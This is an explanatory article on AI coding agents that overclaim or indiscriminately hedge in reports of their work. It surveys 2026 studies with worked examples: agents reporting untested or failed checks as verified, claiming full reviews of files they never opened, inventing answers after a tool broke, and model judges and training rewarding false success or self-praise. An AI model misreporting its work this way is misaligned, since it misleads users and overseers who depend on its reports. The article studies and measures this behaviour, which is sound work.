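# Overclaiming and blanket hedging in AI agents' reports of what they verified

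## What are overclaiming and blanket hedging in an AI agent's report?

Overclaiming and blanket hedging are opposite faults in an AI agent's report of its own work. An agent overclaims when it reports work, checks or results that the record of the task does not support. It hedges indiscriminately when it marks its claims as unverified, or adds many caveats to them, regardless of what the record supports. Overclaiming gives the reader false assurance, while blanket hedging gives the reader very little information. If people penalise an agent only for overclaiming, it can avoid the penalty by hedging everything.

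An agent here is a language model with tools. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, define a software agent as one that plans and acts on its own to accomplish a user's goals, using tools and interacting with its environment. A coding agent such as Claude Code opens files, edits them, runs commands and reads the output. The transcript is the complete record of those actions, including every tool call and result. When the agent stops, it writes a work report, which is a message telling whoever set the task what it changed, what it tested and what is left to do. A claim is a single checkable statement in that report.

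Many users read the report and little else. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 and found that they rarely watched an agent while it worked. One explained that only the end mattered: "what did you do?" Another described eyeballing the agent's closing summary of its changes. Practice varied, and one participant read and approved every line of code. The group was also small, twelve of them worked at one company, and they mostly had small tasks to hand over. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), another interview study of software practitioners, also describes several people who skip the reasoning an agent displays because there is too much of it or it takes too much time.

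A later agent can have even less to go on, because long tasks run over several sessions and the agent that resumes the work starts with a fresh context. A talk summary from the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026) describes a common arrangement in which each new coding session starts by finding the working directory and reading a progress file. If an earlier session recorded something as tested when it wasn't, the next session builds on that false claim. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, point out that such a claim may never be checked again, because whoever continues the work will read the report and won't retrace the actions behind it. Agents also report to other agents within a single task. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, cite Anthropic's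 admission that its model Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from its subagents, the helpers it gives parts of a task to, without verifying them.

### One repair, three reports

Suppose an agent repairs a website's login system, and its report covers ten claims. The transcript establishes six, the agent never tested three others, and the last one failed its test. The table shows three reports the agent could write about the same work, and its final column shows what the users find out in the following weeks.

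| Claims | Transcript | Report A | Report B | Report C | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right password works; a wrong one does not; a blank one brings up an error message; logging out ends the session; idle sessions expire; new accounts can log in | Six tests, all passed | Verified | Verified | Unverified | True |
| Password-reset emails arrive; sign-in through a Google account works | No test | Verified | Not tested | Unverified | True |
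| Login works in the phone app | No test | Verified | Not tested | Unverified | False |
| Accounts lock after five wrong passwords | One test, failed | Verified | Failed | Unverified | False |

A reader who trusts report A releases the repair. Attackers can then guess passwords without limit, and people with the phone app cannot log in. A reader who distrusts report A has to run all ten tests, because nothing in it separates the six sound claims from the other four.

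Report B leaves its reader with a short list of jobs: fix the lock, run three tests, and leave the other six items alone.

The reader of report C has ten tests to run, just like the sceptical reader of report A, and gets no benefit from the seven the agent ran. The broken lock, which the reader most needs to know about, has the same label as the nine other items. Report C looks cautious, but it misdescribes more of the work than report A does. Report A is wrong about the status of four claims, while report C is wrong about the six that passed and also describes a known failure with a word that suggests nobody checked. Some of these mistakes are more serious than others, so any score for the three reports has to give each kind a weight.

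### Was it checked, and is it true?

The word "verified" in report A implies both that the agent checked the claim and that the claim is true. The transcript shows whether the agent checked it, but whether it is true depends on the login system. A claim's evidence status depends only on the transcript, which may establish the claim, contradict it or contain no test of it.

The agent overclaimed when it called password-reset emails verified, even though the emails do arrive, because it had no grounds for saying so. That claim did no harm, but the agent also had no grounds for calling the phone app verified, and the app is broken. The reader couldn't tell the two claims apart, and the word "verified" gave them a reason not to check.

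Smyth and colleagues say an agent overclaims when its final response asserts an action, or a level of completion, that evidence in its own context contradicts. The standard example is an agent saying it read a file it never opened. This definition doesn't depend on the agent's intentions or the quality of its work. Yang and colleagues also count claims whose scope or certainty goes beyond what the records establish, though they warn that such a gap does not by itself make the claim false. For example, a transcript with no test of the reset emails contradicts "I tested the reset emails" but merely fails to support "the reset emails work", so only the wider definition counts the second claim. A reader will rely on both claims in the same way, which is a good reason to prefer the wider definition for work reports.

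Agents sometimes give answers that look right without having seen the evidence for them, and Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured how often in *EVIDENT*. They gave 220 tasks to agents that operate a web browser, and listed the evidence that a sound answer to each task would need. In one example, a user asks what the health website WebMD says about burnout. The agent replied that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition, but it had reached only a page of loosely related search results, and the statement never appeared on its screen. An agent built on Google's Gemini succeeded on 83.2% of the tasks when a judge looked at the answer alone, but on only 48.6% when the answer also had to rest on evidence the agent had seen. The difference consists of tasks on which the agent never saw the required evidence (12.7%) and tasks on which it saw the evidence but claimed more than the evidence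 supported (21.8%). This gap is not a rate of false answers, because many of the unsupported answers may well be true. Nam and colleagues also concede that their standard can give too little credit to an agent that combines what it saw with common sense.

A claim can also have support and still be false. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a research assistant for a historical archive. Its search tool fetched at most 20 documents and printed "Found 20 document(s)" for the year 1920, for which the archive held 4,772. An agent that reports 20 as the total has some support for that figure but is badly wrong. Jeffries showed false answers of this type to three verifiers, models that judged whether the tool output supported an answer. They accepted all 30 false answers when the output left out the true total, and rejected all 30 when it was included.

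In a further test in the same study, Jeffries used 46 false answers that agents had written. The test varied the evidence verifiers saw and whether they were asked if the answers were supported or correct. Verifiers who saw only the tool output accepted 96% of the answers as supported and 98% as correct. When verifiers also saw the missing facts, they accepted 61% as supported and none as correct. So comparing a report with its transcript can expose an overclaim, but it does not protect against misleading tool output.

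The amount of evidence needed to establish a claim is partly a matter of choice. *FactReview* (2026), a system for checking claims in research papers, uses four labels. "Supported" requires evidence that covers the claim as stated, and "Flawed" requires a demonstrated contradiction or error. "Questioned" applies when a specific, evidence-backed concern leaves part of the claim open, and "Unverified" applies when the evidence is too thin for any other label. The system offers three thresholds for "Supported". When three checks apply to a claim, the lenient threshold requires one of them to find sufficient support, the moderate threshold requires two, and the strict threshold requires all three.

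A standard that is too strict also causes errors. In one of the reports that Yang and colleagues examined, the agent said that an installation command had created a file. The file was absent beforehand and the installation succeeded, but the agent never checked for the file afterward. An automated detector flagged the claim, while the human annotators accepted it because the command normally creates that file. The annotators seem right, because if every such inference needed its own confirmation, the report would be close to report C.

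### Omission, abstention, task failure and factual error

Of the other faults a report can have, omission is the closest to these two. If the login agent listed only its six passed tests, every sentence would be accurate, but the reader would not know about the lock. When an agent in Smyth and colleagues' experiments did not open every file it was supposed to review, they classified its response as an explicit overclaim, an omission, or an admission, in which the agent disclosed the gap. They count both overclaims and omissions as misleading, which is fair from the reader's point of view. The distinction still matters when designing a penalty, because an agent can avoid a penalty on false statements by saying less.

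Agents can omit successes as well as gaps. Yang and colleagues describe an agent's report that it had added a tooltip, a small pop-up explanation, in seven places in an interface, when in one of them it had only imported the supporting code. A good correction keeps the six places the agent did update and flags the other one. Withdrawing the whole claim would remove the error but also leave out the six completed updates.

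Abstention means declining to assert a particular claim or answer a particular question rather than risk an error. In report B, the agent rightly abstains on the phone app because it ran no test of it. Blanket hedging is abstention that doesn't depend on the evidence, so the number of caveats alone can't show that a report is hedging this way. Report C would have been accurate if the agent had run no tests at all.

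Task failure is a fault in the agent's work, not in its report. The lock is broken in all three versions of the story, and report B describes it correctly. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents, separates faulty implementation from inaccurate self-reporting, in which the agent reports partial or unverified work as complete. The two occur in the same session about 1.2 times as often as they would by chance, but either can occur without the other.

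Overclaiming also differs from ordinary factual error, including what people usually call hallucination. Hallucinations are judged against the input or the facts of the world, but overclaims, as Smyth and colleagues put it, are judged against the agent's own tool records, which the agent already has. An agent that repeats a misleading figure from a search tool has made a factual error, whereas one that reports a search it never ran has overclaimed, even if the figure it gives is right.

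### Precision, recall, calibration and resolution

Four measures quantify these distinctions. Two of them, precision and recall, concern evidence status. Precision is the share of claims reported as verified that the transcript establishes. It is 6 ÷ 10 = 60% for report A and 100% for report B. Report C contains no claim of verification, so its precision is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined, and checking precision alone would reveal no problem. Recall is the share of established claims that the agent reports as verified. It is 0 ÷ 6 = 0% for report C and 100% for report B. Report A also has 100% recall, because an agent that reports every claim as verified includes all the established ones.

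Precision and recall can both be perfect even when a report leaves out an important finding. If the agent in report B had listed the broken lock under "not tested", both measures would have stayed at 100%, but the reader would have lost the most useful line in the report.

Calibration and resolution concern truth, and they apply when a speaker attaches a degree of confidence to each claim. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches how often such claims prove true. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) defines it formally as the condition that, for any confidence level c, an answer given with confidence c has probability c of being correct. Eight of the ten login claims prove true, so an agent that gave each one 80% confidence would be perfectly calibrated. If "verified" is taken to mean certainty, Report A is 20 points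 too confident.

But a reader who gets "80%" ten times over learns nothing about which items to test. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the same observation about a model that always states a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. What such a model lacks is resolution, which measures how well stated confidence separates the claims that prove true from those that do not. To compute it, one groups the claims by stated confidence, takes the difference between each group's share of true claims and the overall share, squares it, and averages over all the claims. Suppose the agent in report B had put 100% on the six passed items, 67% on the three untested ones and 0% on the lock. Its resolution would be (6 × 0.20² + 3 × 0.13² + 1 × 0.80²) ÷ 10 ≈ 0.09. For the flat 80% it is zero, and the most that anyone could reach on these ten claims is 0.16. (Ten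 claims are of course far too few to measure either property in a real agent.)

Real models show the same split between calibration and resolution. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several ways of obtaining a model's confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 0.036 when the model stated its confidence in words and 0.043 for a signal based on consensus in its behaviour, a difference small enough to be noise. But the consensus signal had more than twice the resolution, although the pooled comparison used somewhat different questions for each signal.

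An agent with poor resolution can keep its errors low only by withholding many correct answers, even if its stated confidence is well calibrated. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and separates right from wrong about as well as published studies suggest real models do. To bring its errors down to 5% by withholding answers, the model would have to discard 52% of its correct ones.

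### A plugin that passed its test

An agent that can consult a transcript is often better placed, because it can state exactly what it tested. In one case that Yang and colleagues collected, an agent rebuilt a plugin for OpenCode, a coding tool. It tested the plugin's initialisation on its own, using a mock client in place of the program that the plugin would normally communicate with. The test passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent then told the user that the plugin "should start normally" and assured them that startup would not hang. Startup hung when the user tried it immediately afterwards.

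The test and its figure of 19 milliseconds were sound. The agent overclaimed by inferring another result from them, because the test didn't involve OpenCode's actual services. The word "should" doesn't fix this. Yang and colleagues grant that it preserved some uncertainty, but the closing assurance went beyond it, and the user can't tell from a general "should" which part is uncertain.

They suggest reporting that initialisation with a mock client completed in 19 milliseconds, then adding, "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked." This is no longer than a vague disclaimer. A disclaimer such as "I cannot confirm that the plugin works" would also have spared the user the false assurance, but it would have omitted the agent's one finding, that the plugin could initialise by itself. That finding suggests looking for the cause of the hang in the services that the test left out.

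## How often do agents overclaim, and how often do they hedge too much?

About a third of the reports that coding agents write in ordinary use contain at least one overclaim. Two studies of the same collection of real sessions support that estimate. Other measurements from 2026 range from 0.1% to 80%, mostly because researchers counted different things. None of these studies counted needless caveats, so they give no comparable estimate for blanket hedging.

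### Real coding sessions

SWE-chat is a public collection of sessions that developers recorded while working with coding agents on their own projects. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) describes a release with 5,851 sessions from 205 projects. Claude Code accounts for 83% of the sessions.

Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of 435 agent reports (37.24%), and 57 of those 162 contained three or more. To collect the reports, they drew 500 SWE-chat sessions at random, picked one report from each session that had any, and excluded messages that did not clearly report work. One author compared the claims with the conversation and tool records up to that point, and another verified the labels. They counted a claim as unfaithful if it contradicted or went beyond the records, but the lack of a test was not enough by itself.

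Individual claims are faulty less often than whole reports. Yang and colleagues tested an automated detector on 2,356 of the labelled claims, and its accuracy scores imply that 484, or about one in five, were unfaithful. "Unfaithful" is slightly broader than "overclaimed" because it includes some plain mistakes about how a tool behaves.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports a similar figure, obtained with a different method. Zhang works at Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for studying agents' transcripts, and used a language model to judge about 8,600 sessions, some from SWE-chat and some from Transluce's own coding. The judge looked for overselling, which Zhang defines as leading a reasonable user to think the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly verified than the transcript supports, when the agent could easily have given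 the accurate picture. The judge found overselling in 34.7% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions.

Transluce's judge considered everything the agent told the user during a session, including commit messages and documentation, and still counted an agent as overclaiming if it later corrected itself. This should raise the rate relative to the other method. But the judge also ignored claims too minor to affect what the user would do next, which should lower it. The closeness of 34.7% and 37.24% is therefore probably partly luck, though it is still reassuring that human annotators and a model judge produced such similar rates.

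Most of this overselling is fairly mild. In one borderline example from Transluce, an agent added a link to a website's menu and listed it under "Verified working", although the agent could not see the page, which was behind a login. The user could check the link by glancing at the menu.

Transluce classed the overselling as severe in only 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions, meaning that it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live or data loss. One agent was supposed to interview a user about product decisions, but its question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up an answer to every question and saved the answers in a file that later agents would treat as settled. The user then asked where the answers had come from.

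In Transluce's own sessions the rates were far lower, at 5.7% for any overselling and 0.1% for severe cases. The judge and rubric were the same, but the people, projects and mix of models differed, and the published rates are not enough to tell which of these caused the gap.

Tang and colleagues' study of 20,574 sessions is larger than either. Its best-known figure is that inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes they found, as Smyth and colleagues note. Because this is a share of misalignment episodes, it does not measure how likely a session is to contain a false report. Tang and colleagues found the episodes through developers' corrections and complaints, so their count would miss overclaims that developers believed, which are the most misleading ones.

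### What the false claims are about, and what they cost

Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 of Tang and colleagues' annotations and kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then conceded or corrected it. They sorted 339 such claims into four categories. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some claims belong to two categories.

| Category | Claims | Example |
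|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | An agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the finished work to the wrong branch of the project |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | An agent added four to-do files to the existing six and reported fourteen |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | An agent blamed one audio component for a silent player, though no test had isolated it |
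| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | An agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" when the health check was for the previous version |

In 110 of the claims in the largest category, the agent said something was complete when a required piece was missing. In another 71, it promised behaviour that failed under a condition the task included. In the remaining 56, it treated an intermediate result as proof that the feature worked, as the agent with the OpenCode plugin did.

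Many of these agents had edited the right files, run tests and passed them, so a reader who asks only whether the tests passed would accept many of the false reports. The 69.3% figure may be somewhat high for agents' reports in general, because users are more likely to notice a feature that doesn't work than a result credited to the wrong version.

In the cases Yang and colleagues could trace, correcting the problem took an average of 4.3 more turns from the user and 12.71 minutes of agent time. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, but a tenth of the cases took more than 32 minutes. These times cover only the periods when the agent was responding or running tools, so they exclude the time users spent reading and testing. Some of the effort went into work the task needed anyway. For example, the agent that had sent its changes to the wrong branch still had to deliver them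 to the right one.

Users were also less happy, with a model labelling 40.28% of their messages in these exchanges as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% of messages from other SWE-chat sessions. Some of that gap exists because each exchange begins with a complaint, but the share was still 30.71% without those first complaints.

### Reviews of many files

Real sessions show how often overclaiming happens, but it can be hard to establish exactly what an agent should have done. Smyth and colleagues avoided that problem with OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks in which an agent has to review between 100 and 519 files. One task is to audit the security of a billing service, and another is to vet 240 mathematical proofs. Each collection of files fits within the context window of every commercial model tested, so an agent had no technical need to skip anything. The prompt also asked the agent to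 say how it had scoped its review.

Twelve models attempted each of five tasks 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks, leaving 1,140 runs. An agent counted as having looked at a file if one line unique to that file appeared anywhere in its tool results. Even by this generous test, agents skipped at least one file in 774 runs (67.9%).

A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, then read the reports from those 774 incomplete runs. The agent claimed a complete review in 409, neither claimed one nor mentioned the gap in 213, and disclosed the gap in 152. The reports in the first two groups are misleading, and they make up 80.4% of the total.

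Some of the false claims were extreme. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and told the user that it had read all of them in full. Omissions could be subtler. GPT-5.6-terra, an OpenAI model, correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service, but it didn't mention that it had never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file does not show the agent what is in it.

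The models compare very differently depending on whether silence counts as overclaiming. Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed a full review in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs, the lowest rate of the twelve models, while Claude Opus 5 did so in 59.0%. But Grok-4.6 said nothing about the gap in another 65.9%, and Opus 5 never did that. When explicit claims and silence are both counted, Opus 5 has the lowest rate at 59.0%, Grok-4.6 rises to 75.6%, and GPT-5.6-luna has the highest at 96.2%.

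To find out whether the gaps mattered, Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each collection. Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by runs that touched every file. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines but only 1.8% when they had not, so any agent that skips files will miss more. The 1.8-fold difference is better read as what a user stands to lose by believing the claim, not as evidence that overclaiming makes an agent a worse reviewer.

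The figure is also rough because it pools tasks of unequal difficulty. In runs where the agent admitted a gap, it missed 76.8% of the defects, more than in any other group. Agents admitted gaps especially often in the proof review, where the errors were hard to spot.

The 80.4% figure is biased in both directions. It misses some overclaims because the benchmark could not count an agent that accessed every file as overclaiming, however little of each file it had read. GPT-5.6-sol passed after telling the user it had read all 240 proofs, when it had seen only 57% of the lines. The benchmark also doesn't count the false claims Smyth and colleagues describe, in which agents opened a faulty proof, restated the bad step correctly without noticing the change, and then certified that they had checked the argument line by line.

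However, the researchers designed the tasks to make thorough review laborious, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They warn against applying their rates to agents' work in general. The four-out-of-five figure covers only long, tedious reviews that the agent failed to finish.

### Scientific requests, and judges who disagree

Outside software, the best evidence comes from *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026). *K-Bench* gave nine models the same 178 opening requests that users had sent to a scientific agent service, with any attached files. Three judge models assessed each of the 1,602 runs based on the request, the final answer, a digest of every tool call and the files the agent had produced.

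The judges could attach any of 16 failure tags. The most common was overclaiming, defined as a final answer that "overstates quality, completeness, or certainty of what was done". It appeared on 31.4% of the 4,806 assessments.

The share of runs with the tag depends on how many judges have to agree. At least one judge attached it to 54.4% of runs, at least two to 26.9%, and all three to 12.9%. In about half of the runs that got the tag, only one judge attached it. The judges also scored each run's honesty from 0 to 10. Two judges' scores were within a point of each other only 65% of the time, and the judges agreed less about how to rank the runs on honesty than on any other quality. No human scored any of the runs, so there is no evidence of which judge's threshold was right.

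Overclaiming rates differ even more between models, from 6.4% of assessments for GPT-5.6-sol to 68.2% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. But GPT-5.6-sol was also one of the judges, and Brueckner and colleagues found that it scored its own runs 0.83 points higher overall than its general strictness and its peers' scores would predict. The same tendency may have lowered its overclaiming rate.

OverclaimBench gives another reason for caution about that 6.4%. In its tests, GPT-5.6-sol falsely claimed a full review in 34 of 100 runs and did not disclose the gap in 22 more. Claude Opus 5 had similar rates in both studies, with the tag on 32.6% of its assessments in K-Bench and false claims in 36 of 100 runs in OverclaimBench. Opus 5's rate is therefore about five times GPT-5.6-sol's in K-Bench, but in OverclaimBench the two are about level on explicit false claims, and Opus 5 does better once omissions are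 counted. It seems unwise to treat any of these rates as a fixed property of a model.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model decide whether claims in SWE-chat reports matched the agents' logs, then coded 99 of the claims by hand. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human coder found unsupported. They reported this failure and drew no conclusions from the resulting rate. The judge in OverclaimBench had an easier task because it received a list of the files that the agent had and had not touched.

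### How much a report leaves out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the agent's final report mentioned about one in eleven of its actions. When they gave a model only the report and asked it to reconstruct the log as a list of action types, the model recovered roughly a fifth of the list.

The one-in-eleven figure is low largely because of the method. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so a sentence about editing twelve files would account for a single edit. The agents' reports contain about four claims on average, while a session has about 65 tool calls. A good report should also leave out most actions, such as opening files on the way to a fix. The share was about the same whether or not the session later needed human correction, which suggests that it is a poor indicator of problems.

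The further an agent's work departed from its stated plan, the more its report leaned towards the plan, although reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the actual work. An agent that changes course is therefore somewhat more likely to report what it planned to do instead of what it did.

An omission matters if the missing fact would have changed the reader's mind. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) describes a similar test, which compares the instructions a reader gives after seeing only the report with those given after the missing facts are restored. In the login example, learning about the broken lock would change the next instruction, but seeing the list of files opened would not.

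### Why the rates run from 0.1% to 80%

The table puts the main figures side by side.

| Study | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | False claim of a full review, or silence about the gap | 774 incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| Smyth and colleagues | The same | All 1,140 reviews | 54.6% |
| Brueckner and colleagues | Overclaiming, according to at least one of three judges | 1,602 scientific runs | 54.4% |
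| Brueckner and colleagues | Overclaiming, according to all three judges | 1,602 scientific runs | 12.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one unfaithful claim | 435 SWE-chat reports | 37.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | An unfaithful claim | 2,356 claims in SWE-chat reports | 20.5% |
| Transluce | Any overselling | 4,788 SWE-chat sessions | 34.7% |
| Transluce | Severe overselling | 4,788 SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% |
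| Transluce | Any overselling | 3,627 of its own sessions | 5.7% |
| Transluce | Severe overselling | 3,627 of its own sessions | 0.1% |

Severity explains the largest drop, from 34.7% to 1.8% in Transluce's results. Both figures come from the same sessions and the same judge, but only about one in nineteen oversold sessions met the higher severity threshold. The lower figure is more relevant to someone worried about disasters, while the higher one is more useful for deciding whether to reread a report.

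The choice of denominator can reverse a conclusion. In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required six models to delegate part of the review to subagents or forbade it. Delegation helped the agents get through more files, so the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 without it to 195 with it. Misleading reports therefore fell from 46.0% of all runs to 30.5%. But among incomplete reviews, the misleading share rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. A user who asks an agent for a review would care most about the first comparison, because it gives the chance of receiving a misleading report. The second is closer to a measure of honesty, because it covers only the runs in which the agent had unfinished work to disclose.

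Counting by larger units, such as whole reports, also gives higher rates of overclaiming. A report with six claims has six chances to contain a false one, so more than a third of reports can contain a false claim when only a fifth of all claims are false. Longer reports will tend to score worse on this measure even if each claim is equally reliable.

The task also matters, though its effect is harder to isolate. Transluce's own sessions had one-sixth as much overselling as the SWE-chat sessions. In K-Bench, judges applied the overclaiming tag to 33.9% of assessments when the request included files and to 25.4% when it did not.

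The SWE-chat figures are the most relevant to an ordinary coding report, but they are becoming dated. Of the 4,788 sessions that Transluce judged for overselling, 3,741 used Claude Opus 4.6. Transluce's rates by model range from 62.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 17.4% for the newer Opus 4.7. That gap is only weak evidence of progress, because each of the two rates rests on fewer than 50 sessions and Transluce warns that developers give different models different work. OverclaimBench and K-Bench tested newer models, from the summer of 2026, and several of them still overclaimed often.

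Model developers have begun to track overclaiming too. Smyth and colleagues point out that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the system cards, or safety documents, that it publishes with its Claude 5 models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic.

### The missing count of needless caveats

Most of these studies could not have detected blanket hedging. Report C in the login example, which marked all ten claims as unverified, would score well in several of them. K-Bench has no failure tag for needless caveats, and its honesty scale deducts points for overstatement and unflagged uncertainty but not for flagging too much. Its separate communication scale comes closest to penalizing needless caveats, by marking down answers "padded with boilerplate".

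Under Transluce's rubric, the judge leaves honest hedges out of the claims it collects. A hedge must name the specific gap, so "let me know if you hit issues" would not excuse an untested feature. But report C names every item as unverified, including the six that passed, so the judge would probably not flag it. Yang and colleagues' taxonomy has no subtype for an agent that understates what it established. Tang and colleagues relied on developers' complaints, and developers are presumably less likely to complain about an unnecessary warning than about a broken login.

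OverclaimBench, by design, does not measure how often agents hedge too much. When an agent has touched every file, a script assigns the label and no judge checks what the report says about coverage. An agent that read everything but warned that it might have missed some files would get the same label as one that correctly reported a full review. In 366 runs, the agent touched every file, and needless caveats about coverage would be easiest to find in those runs.

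The results for the incomplete runs depend heavily on what the judge accepts as an admission. Smyth and colleagues say that a report is an admission if it "discloses incomplete coverage", and that a disclosed qualification can excuse a false claim of full reading. They do not say how specific the disclosure has to be, and they plan to share the judge's prompts only with vetted researchers. The admissions they print are all specific. In one, Claude Opus 5 said it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and described the 113 unread proofs in one folder as the main gap. These examples don't show how the judge would treat a routine disclaimer, such as "this review may not be exhaustive" from an agent that skipped 100 files.

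Smyth and colleagues had the judge assess each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times, and it gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of the runs. The judge may be applying a stable rule about vague disclaimers, but its consistency doesn't show whether that rule is lenient or strict.

How much hedging these runs could contain depends on whether a routine disclaimer counts as an admission. If it does, at most 152 of the 774 reports hedged about coverage at all, and blanket hedging was uncommon. If it doesn't, some of the 213 omissions may also have contained a disclaimer.

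Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted about 20,600 claims from agents' final reports in SWE-chat, and only 1,075 of them, or 5%, were statements that the agent had *not* done something. That share should be much higher if agents routinely listed everything they had left untested. Even the 5% includes harmless remarks such as "I did not modify the config". This is some evidence that these agents rarely wrote reports made up mainly of untested items. The researchers did not look for expressions of doubt, such as a warning that a fix might not work, so the frequency of vaguer caveats is unknown.

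## Which rewards push an agent towards each failure?

An agent gains by overclaiming when its grader rewards work that looks finished. If the grader penalises false claims but not the withholding of true ones, the agent gains by hedging everything. These incentives shape behaviour through reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and high-scoring behaviour is made more likely. The grader can be a set of automatic tests, a person, or another model.

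### Paying for work that looks finished

A grader that reads only the closing message cannot tell report A in the login example from an accurate report on ten successful tests. It would probably score report A above report B, which lists one failure and three gaps. Training on those scores would teach the agent to write reports like A.

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, 2026), Ryan Greenblatt argues that training has already pushed models towards overclaiming. Greenblatt mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on large tasks that are hard to check. The models tended to skip the trickier parts and then finish with a long list of accomplishments, sometimes with checkmarks. When Greenblatt asked whether they had completed the full instructions, they typically said at once that they had not. Greenblatt calls this tendency apparent-success-seeking, because the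 model tries to appear successful, possibly at the expense of other aims. Greenblatt suspects that it comes from a jumble of habits rather than one coherent goal, and that these habits scored well in training because the graders could not check difficult work properly.

The observations are informative, though they come from one user with unusually demanding tasks. Greenblatt offers the concept "speculatively" and tentatively guesses that training rewarded models for skipping the parts where they might visibly fail. Greenblatt also acknowledges that some of the failures may reflect a lack of ability.

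Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested one link in this chain: whether model judges accept false reports of success. The main test used simulated customer-service conversations in which a database shows whether the agent did the job. In one, an airline agent announces a $686 refund that the database does not contain. Five judge models assessed a sample of 295 conversations under several sets of instructions. The best combination of judge and instructions separated false successes from real ones with an AUROC of 0.64, which is the chance that the judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help.

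Another of Advani's comparisons matters more for training because it covers only conversations in which the agent had failed. The judges tended to rate a false claim of success as more complete than an admission of failure. The AUROCs of 0.18 to 0.30 imply that the false claim scored higher in roughly 70% to 82% of pairs, counting ties as half. Training on such scores would tend to reward agents for claiming success when they have failed.

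Confident wording explains part of this preference. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges scored conversations that used the language of completion 0.27 to 0.36 points more favourably than those that used the language of failure, regardless of the outcome. When Advani rewrote honest admissions in a confident style in a preliminary test, about 20–25% of verdicts flipped. But wording cannot be the only cause, because the judges still favoured the false successes when the agent's words were removed, leaving only the user's requests and the tool outputs. An agent that gives up and transfers the customer to a human may also leave signs of failure in the tool outputs.

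Human graders may have a similar bias. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports, citing earlier research, that human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models trained on their choices learn the same preference.

### What training on such graders does

Advani only measured judges, whereas *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) trained a model on a judge's scores. The model simulates the environments in which agents work. When an agent types a command, for example, the model predicts what the terminal will display. The judge scored each prediction on five qualities. The model began to insert assurances into the simulated output, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. This raised its scores without making the simulation more accurate.

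The Qwen Team responded with three measures. It based part of the reward on programs that checked correctness, required the judge to use exact matching wherever the right output was predictable, and filtered out the model's reasoning so that the judge saw only the prediction. The team gives an example of the problem but no rate, so its frequency is unclear. The model was also simulating tool output rather than reporting on its own work, although an agent's closing message would offer the same opportunity.

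Yang and colleagues mention a similar case, in which an assistant trained with a method called SALMON learned to append remarks that its answers were helpful or perfect, until its developers added a principle against judging its own performance. As evidence that praise has limits, Yang and colleagues cite a test in which persuasive responses with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. Self-praise probably works best when it accompanies plausible work, as it would in most agents' reports.

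*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) describes an experiment on how an unchecked claim can become a habit. Small language models judged a mixture of correct and buggy Python programs. A model could answer "correct" and earn a fixed reward without any check, or answer "buggy" and give an input meant to make the program fail, earning a reward only if it did. Answering "correct" on a buggy program is therefore a bluff that is always rewarded. If the bluff earns b, and an attempt to expose the bug earns r with probability p, bluffing has the higher expected reward whenever b exceeds p × r.

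When they tried, the two code models could find a working input for a little over 70% of the buggy programs. In one run for each model, a bluff earned 1 point and a successful attempt about 1.3, so an attempt was worth 0.95 on average. By the end of training, both models called at least 97% of the buggy programs correct. When an attempt was worth 2 points on average, neither model ended up bluffing almost every time. In a version with logic puzzles, a simple classifier could still read the right answer from the internal activations of models that had learned to bluff, which suggests that training had changed what they reported but not what they could work out.

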